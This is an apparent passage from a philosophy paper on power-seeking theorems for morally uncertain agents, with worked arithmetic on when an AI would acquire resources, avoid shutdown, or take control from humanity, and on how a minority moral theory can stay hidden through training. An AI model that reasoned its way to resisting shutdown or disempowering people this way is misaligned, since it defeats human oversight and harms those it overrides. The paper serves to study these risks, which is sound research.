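In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have 1/6 each. Neither set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the other, because the probabilities in the first are always 0 and 1/3, while those in the second are always 1/2 and 1/6.

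| Kind of theory | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other three | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

On a theory of the first kind, every outcome is acceptable except a single disaster, so the power to rule out an outcome is worth more than the power to promote one. On a theory of the second kind, only one outcome has any value, so the power to promote an outcome is worth more. Tarsney calls agents with the first kind of goal "easy to please" and agents with the second "hard to please". Even an observer who has no idea which outcome matters to an agent may need to know which kind of agent it is.

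The same goes for an agent's own moral credences. Suppose the agent will learn the correct theory on arrival and has a credence of p in theories of the first kind, spread evenly over which outcome is the disaster. The remaining credence is in theories of the second kind, also spread evenly. The two positions are then worth

Rule out: p + (1 − p)/3

Favour: 5p/6 + (1 − p)/2

Ruling out is better if p is greater than 1/2. With ten outcomes and Tarsney's general version of the two positions, p would have to exceed 0.625. The agent's credences are symmetric between outcomes whatever p is, so an appeal to symmetry couldn't settle the choice.

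Real agents face similar choices. For example, the founder could fund either a watchdog that could block one harmful policy or a research institute that could advance one promising cause. The watchdog gives her more useful power if she is mostly torn between views about what we must avoid, while the institute gives her more if she is mostly torn between ideals.

### Whether aversion to power is as likely as attraction

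Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, but he acknowledges that an agent might also object to seeking power as such. He suggests that this may not matter much to an observer who doesn't know the agent's preferences, because an intrinsic aversion to seeking power seems no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to it. Agents with such attitudes might then still choose power more often than not, though he leaves a full investigation to future work.

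The arithmetic supports him, given the ignorance. Suppose 60% of possible agents have feelings about power strong enough to override everything else, and half of these dislike it. The other 40% choose between Settle and Acquire on the merits of the outcomes, and acquire with probability 2/3. Overall, the probability of acquiring is

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.57

Strong feelings that are evenly balanced push this probability towards one-half but never below it.

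I doubt that moral credences are balanced in this way. People have argued at length that it is wrong to dominate others, to rule them without their consent, or to hold power that nobody can take away. Far fewer have argued that an agent ought to hold power for its own sake. Some views come close, such as those that treat a person's freedom or range of capabilities as good in itself, and these would favour some kinds of power. But the even split followed from ignorance, so it gives no reason to expect balanced credences in a thoughtful agent that has read the arguments.

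An uneven split can reverse the result for an agent that follows My Favourite Option. Suppose the agent has credence q in theories that forbid acquiring regardless of the consequences, has no credence in theories that require it, and divides the rest equally between T1, T2 and T3. Acquire is then right with probability 2(1 − q)/3, which is below one-half when q exceeds 1/4.

The size of the objection also matters under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). In the previous section, with γ = 0.9, equal credences and full learning, Acquire was better only if the penalty on the resource-rich state was below 3. That limit rises to 12 if only a quarter of the agent's credence, spread evenly across the three theories, carries the penalty.

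Relabelling hides this imbalance. The orbit of a theory that penalises the resource-rich state also contains a theory that penalises the waiting state by the same amount, and the two count equally. An agent with invariant credences would have to find it as plausible that waiting for an outcome is wrong as that having great resources is.

### A test for uneven credences

We can measure how much unevenness a count of relabellings can tolerate. Suppose that at most 1/(n + 1) of an orbit disfavours power, which is what Turner and Tadepalli's theorem guarantees when the powerful side contains n suitable copies of the other. If the orbit has N members, equal weighting gives each a probability of 1/N. Now let the probabilities differ, but suppose that none is more than w times as large as this. At most N/(n + 1) members disfavour power and each has a probability of at most w/N, so

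chance of disfavouring power ≤ w/(n + 1)

If "most" covers moral theories, the chance that one disfavours power is the agent's own credence in such theories. If it covers credence distributions over those theories, the chance is an observer's probability that an unknown agent has credences that disfavour power.

In the choice between Settle and Acquire, the three theories T1, T2 and T3 form a small orbit if we relabel only the outcomes, and n is 2. If the agent's credences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest is 2.1 times its value under equal weighting. The limit is therefore 2.1/3, or 0.7. This equals the agent's credence in T1 because T1, the most likely theory, is the one that favours Settle. If the credence of 0.7 were in T2 instead, the limit would still be 0.7, but the true figure, the credence in T1, would be at most 0.3.

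w must be less than (n + 1)/2 to guarantee that the chance of disfavouring power is less than one-half. If an agent divides its credence evenly among some members of the orbit and gives the rest none, w equals N divided by the number of members it gives credence to. The last column of the table gives the share of the orbit that the agent must give credence to for the guarantee to hold.

| Copies (n) | Most of the orbit that can disfavour power | w must be below | Share of the orbit the agent must take seriously |
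|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.5 | More than 67% |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2.5 | More than 40% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 5 | More than 20% |
| 99 | 1/100 | 50 | More than 2% |

Moral credences will often fail this test. In the example with torture, the agent takes only one theory out of 120 seriously, so w is 120, and the limit is below one-half only if no member of the orbit disfavours power. The test is more useful when all the members are credible, as when an agent is unsure which of a hundred similar communities has the strongest claim on its help. If the agent were ten times as confident in one community's claim as equal weighting would allow, and power kept 99 of the communities within reach while refraining kept only one, its credence in theories that disfavour power could be at most 10%.

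An agent's theories usually belong to several orbits. We can apply the test to each orbit separately, using the agent's credences conditional on that orbit, and then average the limits, weighting each by the agent's credence in its orbit.

The test limits the total credence in theories that disfavour power, which is enough for an agent that uses My Favourite Option. An agent that uses MEC also has to compare the stakes. If theories with a combined credence of 10% disfavour power, they outweigh the rest whenever the average loss they assign to power is more than nine times the average gain the other theories assign to it.

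## From keeping options open to taking control from others

An agent that passes all the checks so far has a reason to gain power, but we still need to know how much power it would pursue and whether it would take that power from others. A founder with such a reason, for example, would normally build her institution, not try to take over the country. Unless a source is named, the worked figures and extensions below don't come from published work.

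### How much power is enough

Thorstad thinks the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs a stronger claim than either of the two he finds in Bostrom's thesis. Power may help with many goals, and many agents may pursue it, without any of them pursuing it very far. He notes that most people want some money but hardly anyone wants to rule the world. The stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

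He accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*, which means supporting a different premise from the one the argument needs. Their results about shutdown suggest that an agent already pursuing control over humanity would resist attempts to switch it off. This is a good reply to someone who plans to rely on the off switch, but it gives no reason to expect agents to pursue control in the first place. Their results about POWER don't give a reason either, because the goals that more POWER helps an agent achieve could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

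Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, conjecturing that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that they offer little argument for this. Borrowing a point from Gallow, he adds that a bias towards keeping options open is not a bias towards making those options as secure as possible. His criticism seems fair, because an MDP contains only one decision-maker and represents other people, if at all, as part of the environment.

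Moral uncertainty gives an agent some reason to stop short of total control. Suppose it has credences of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 in five theories, and will learn which is correct before choosing an outcome. Each theory assigns value 1 to a different outcome and 0 to the rest. Access to the outcomes favored by the three most probable theories gives the agent an expected value of 0.85. Access to the other two adds 0.15, and these may be the hardest to get without taking something from others.

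This reasoning fails if more resources are always useful under one of the theories. Thorstad describes a misaligned agent that values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He calls this *rapid swamping*. A fanatical theory could cause rapid swamping in a morally uncertain agent even if the agent had very little credence in that theory.

### When one agent's power costs another's

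An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza together who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each person therefore has absolute power over the pizza, in the sense that each could bring about any possible order with certainty. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not defer to each other, because one person can then secure an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. He leaves open when most agents would have reason to disempower others.

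An agent's uncertainty does not by itself create this kind of conflict. The founder can want to be able to fund either of two causes without wanting to stop anyone else from funding them. Conflict arises when other people would use the same resources for something that is worthless according to most of her theories.

Tarsney expects his results to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Many ordinary positions cannot be ranked by power, but no position is better for an expected utility maximiser than absolute power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so an agent with little influence might give up a lot or take large risks to get it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the results about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have many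 rivals, and where seeking power is usually risky and rules out some good things, such as a quiet private life.

Absolute power also appeals to an agent with credence in T1, T2 and T3 because it puts A, B and C all within reach. At credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, having all three within reach is worth 0.40 + 0.60q, as before, where q is the chance of learning the correct theory in time. Suppose the agent must either settle or attempt to gain absolute power, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing of value. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 40% when q is 1, 57% when q is 0.5, and 87% when q is 0.1. An agent certain of T1 would never make the attempt, because settling already gives it A. So an uncertain agent that expects to learn can be more willing to gamble for control than a certain one.

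Some outcomes are hard to reach by taking control from others. If a moral theory values a society in which nobody can overrule everyone else, an agent with absolute power can satisfy that theory only by giving up the power for good and convincing people that it has done so.

### Options in other people's hands

POWER measures what a single agent can bring about, but under many moral theories an outcome is equally good whoever brings it about. Under those theories, an option is still open if somebody else can take it. For example, if a vaccine will need funding in ten years, it does not matter whose money pays for it.

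Suppose an agent can either control the resource-rich state itself, with a 0.2 chance of learning the correct theory in time, or leave it to other people, who have a 0.8 chance. At the original credences, the state is worth 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.40 if the agent controls it. It is worth 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.55 if other people control it, assuming they would act on the correct theory if they learned it and otherwise choose B, as the agent would. If they might instead waste the resources completely, the agent should still leave the state to them as long as the chance of waste is below about 27%.

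If the others were less likely to learn the truth or more likely to ignore it, the agent would do better to keep control. A theory that gives the agent duties of its own, such as keeping its promises, also gives it a reason to retain what it needs to fulfill them.

The theorems treat shutdown as leaving no options because the agent can do nothing afterwards. But shutdown may leave open most of the options that a morally uncertain AI system cares about, if people can still pursue whatever turns out to be right.

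### Whether uncertainty makes an agent tolerant

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley expects uncertainty about objectives to protect other people. His *pluralistic non-convergence* conjecture, described earlier, makes an exception only for people who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He pairs it with a *totalitarian convergence conjecture* about powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective and always value having more of it. He expects these agents to disempower others in almost all cases. He reasons that almost any specific objective is likely to have somebody acting against it, so the agent may gain by removing that person's ability to act.

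Eckersley argues that AI systems should be uncertain because some plausible ethical principles conflict. Philosophers have shown that certain principles for comparing populations together imply a circle, in which each population is at least as good as the next but the last is better than the first. He proves that if the circle has n steps, any consistent set of probabilities gives at least one of the principles a chance of 1/n or more of being violated. With four steps, that chance is at least 25%.

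But uncertainty affects behaviour only through a decision rule, and the rules he suggests differ from maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Under one of them, an agent takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. With credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and a margin of 0.10, it would ask before choosing between A and B, because the top two credences differ by only 0.05. An agent that often needs to consult people has a reason not to disempower them.

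An MEC agent has no such habit. If it expects to learn nothing, it acts as if it were certain of its averaged reward function. Suppose it divides its credence between two theories that always have a use for more resources and give no weight to people's control over their own lives. It will take people's resources whenever this is safe and profitable, just as an agent certain of either theory would. This is a counterexample to the pluralistic conjecture, unless those people count as a threat to a wide range of objectives. Counting anyone who uses resources as such a threat would make the exception cover almost everybody.

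Eckersley is right that uncertainty can make control less valuable. Suppose an agent can either take control of everything or leave it to other people, who have a 0.6 chance of reaching the right outcome. Each moral theory assigns a value of 1 to the outcome it favors, and an uncertain agent's highest credence in any theory is 0.40. The agent should leave people in control if the expected moral harm of disempowering them, on the same scale, exceeds the value in the last column.

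| Agent | Value of control | Highest acceptable moral cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of one theory | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, will learn the correct theory | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Uncertain, has a 0.5 chance of learning it | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Uncertain, will never learn it | 0.40 | None, since control is worse even without a moral cost |

If an agent is uncertain which moral theory is right and will never find out, it is tolerant here even if it gives no weight to other people's freedom, because they are more likely than it is to get things right. If it is sure to find out, it is as willing to take control as an agent that was certain from the start.

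Since power can also make moral learning less likely, taking control may defeat its own purpose. If the chance of learning falls from 0.5 to 0.3, taking control is worth 0.58, which is less than the value of leaving people in charge.

So the pluralistic conjecture is most plausible for agents that consult others when unsure, or that depend on others for moral evidence. It becomes more plausible as an agent gives more credence to theories on which domination is wrong. The case for taking control is strongest when an agent can work out the truth alone and expects other people to get it wrong, and when overriding them does little harm according to its theories.

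Certainty need not lead to domination either, since an agent could be certain of a theory that forbids it. Eckersley excludes objectives finely tuned to preserve all other agents, and says it is unclear whether such tuning is possible. But a simple prohibition on taking control from people might not need much tuning.

### Goals that fit the training

So far we have taken the agent's credences as given. Developers do not usually write an AI system's goals directly, and the system may end up with goals that differ from the reward they used in training. Turner and colleagues' theory covers optimal policies, and they left extending it to learned policies for future work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) attempt this extension in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

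They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the set of reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which developers reward an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. In an earlier experiment they cite, researchers moved the coin, and the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

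Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new situation in which one action shuts the agent down. They assume the agent has learned a goal, and that training in effect picked this goal at random from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a high discount factor, and that the agent cannot reach any state it visited in training.

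The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose γ is 0.9, shutdown has a reward of 5, and the agent could instead move to a state with a reward of 0.2 and stay there. Staying would give a discounted total of 2, so shutdown is better. After the swap, shutdown gives 0.2 and staying gives a total of 50. The goal still fits the training equally well, because the swap changes rewards only in states the agent never visited.

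If n reachable states can take part in such swaps, Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-one majority in favour of avoiding shutdown holds for each orbit within the compatible set. A state qualifies if the agent's expected discounted visits to it can exceed 1. For example, if the agent first reaches a state on its third step and then stays there, γ must be above about 0.62. As γ rises, more states qualify and the guaranteed majority grows.

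The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the agent cannot return to any training state. Training then has no influence over the rewards that matter in the new situation, so the proof can rearrange them freely. CoinRun suggests that this is too strong. Old and new levels both contain the coin and the end of the level, and the agent's behaviour in the new levels made sense in terms of one of them. A goal with arbitrary rewards in every unseen state would have fitted the training equally well, but it would not have predicted what the agent did.

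### When the compatible goals include moral mixtures

An agent could also finish training with credence in several moral theories. If its behaviour in training was optimal under each theory, it was also optimal under every weighted average of them, because a policy that did better on the average would have to do better on at least one theory. The compatible set therefore contains every mixture of its members, and we cannot tell from behaviour in training whether an agent is certain of one theory or is an MEC agent divided between several that agree about the training cases.

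An agent that is uncertain between moral theories can behave as trained even if one of those theories opposes the trained behaviour. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.6 favours the trained action by 1, and a theory with a credence of 0.4 opposes it by 1. The agent takes the trained action, so its developers see no sign of the minority theory. In a new situation where the theories disagree and the difference between the options is twice as large under the minority theory as under the other, the agent would follow the minority theory, because 0.4 × 2 is greater than 0.6 × 1.

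Krakovna and Kramar's argument extends to these mixtures. Applying the same swap to every theory at once also swaps the averaged rewards. If the agent will learn the correct theory after it survives, staying in operation is worth at least as much as it would be without learning, so the swap still makes the agent avoid shutdown.

However, the ban on negative rewards causes a problem, because removing a moral theory's negative numbers by adding a constant to all of them can change which option is best in this model. It shouldn't, since the zero point of choiceworthiness is arbitrary, but an agent that keeps running collects the constant at every step, while one that shuts down collects it once. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a theory gives 0.5 to shutdown and −0.5 to each step in the best alternative state, where the agent would stay. Shutdown is then worth 0.5 and running is worth −5, so shutdown is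 better. If we add 1.5 to every reward, shutdown is worth 2 and running is worth 10, so running is better.

The single reward for shutdown also has to represent everything that people do afterwards. If a theory assigns 0.6 per step to humanity's future without the agent, its reward for shutdown has to be 60 at γ = 0.99. A relabelling can move that 60 to an ordinary state where the agent could stay forever, receiving 60 at every step for a discounted total of 6,000. Staying in this one state is then worth a hundred times as much as humanity's whole future was under the original theory. Nobody has reason to take the relabelled theory seriously, but it counts as much as any other member of the orbit.

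### Turner's later doubts

Turner now thinks that results about optimal policies are a misleading guide to trained systems. He argues that reward in reinforcement learning mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that the trained agent does not necessarily aim at reward. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly saw agents as reward maximisers.

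A critic had warned Turner about this in an earlier forum exchange. The critic said that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so we can learn little about real agents from it. The critic also suggested that training might be good at producing agents that follow duties and bad at producing agents that plan for consequences. If so, agents trained on almost any reward could do well without seeking power. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note calling his failure to listen a serious error.

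Turner also rejects arguments that predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities. He quotes an example in which researchers trained neural networks on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so counting functions would lead one to expect failure on new problems, but the networks generalise. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random seems open to the same objection. Turner thinks counting settings of a network's parameters would be more appropriate than counting functions, but much harder.

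He still defends the mathematics, and thinks the theorems are informative about decision-makers that choose based on things they care about. He has more hope for the results on retargetability because, as Turner and Tadepalli point out, trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. In a later essay he argues that an agent's behaviour depends on how it selects plans as well as on its environment. If safe plans are less likely to succeed, one agent may still choose a safe plan while another chooses a dangerous one.

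Turner finds too little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity unless someone prompts them to do large-scale tasks, but he still worries about people deliberately building agents. A morally uncertain agent that acts on its theories is the kind of decision-maker he thinks the theorems apply to. His doubts are about whether training produces such agents, so they do not affect the argument about a human founder.

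### Testing the claim on AI systems

Thorstad informally tested one language model, GPT-4o, on a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the scenario, a superintelligent system tries to cure cancer quickly by giving every living person tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad asked the model to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the goal of curing cancer. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that language models are much less likely than simpler systems to pursue a badly specified goal whatever the consequences.

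The test is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because a model from 2024 only described its behaviour in conversation and had no opportunity to act. Thorstad also did not ask it to divide its credence among moral theories.

Researchers could run a direct experiment by turning the choice between Settle and Acquire into a task with real steps. They would tell a model that T1, T2 and T3 were equally likely to be correct. In one version they would promise to reveal the correct theory before the model chose between B and C, and in the other they would say that the model would never find out which theory was correct. An MEC agent should always acquire in the first version and be indifferent in the second. If a model acquired just as often in both, the prospect of moral learning could not explain its behaviour.

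A further version could place the resources with someone known to be reliable who had promised to use them for whichever outcome proved right. The model could leave them there or take them. Since the options would stay open either way, taking the resources would suggest that the model was seeking control rather than just trying to keep options open.
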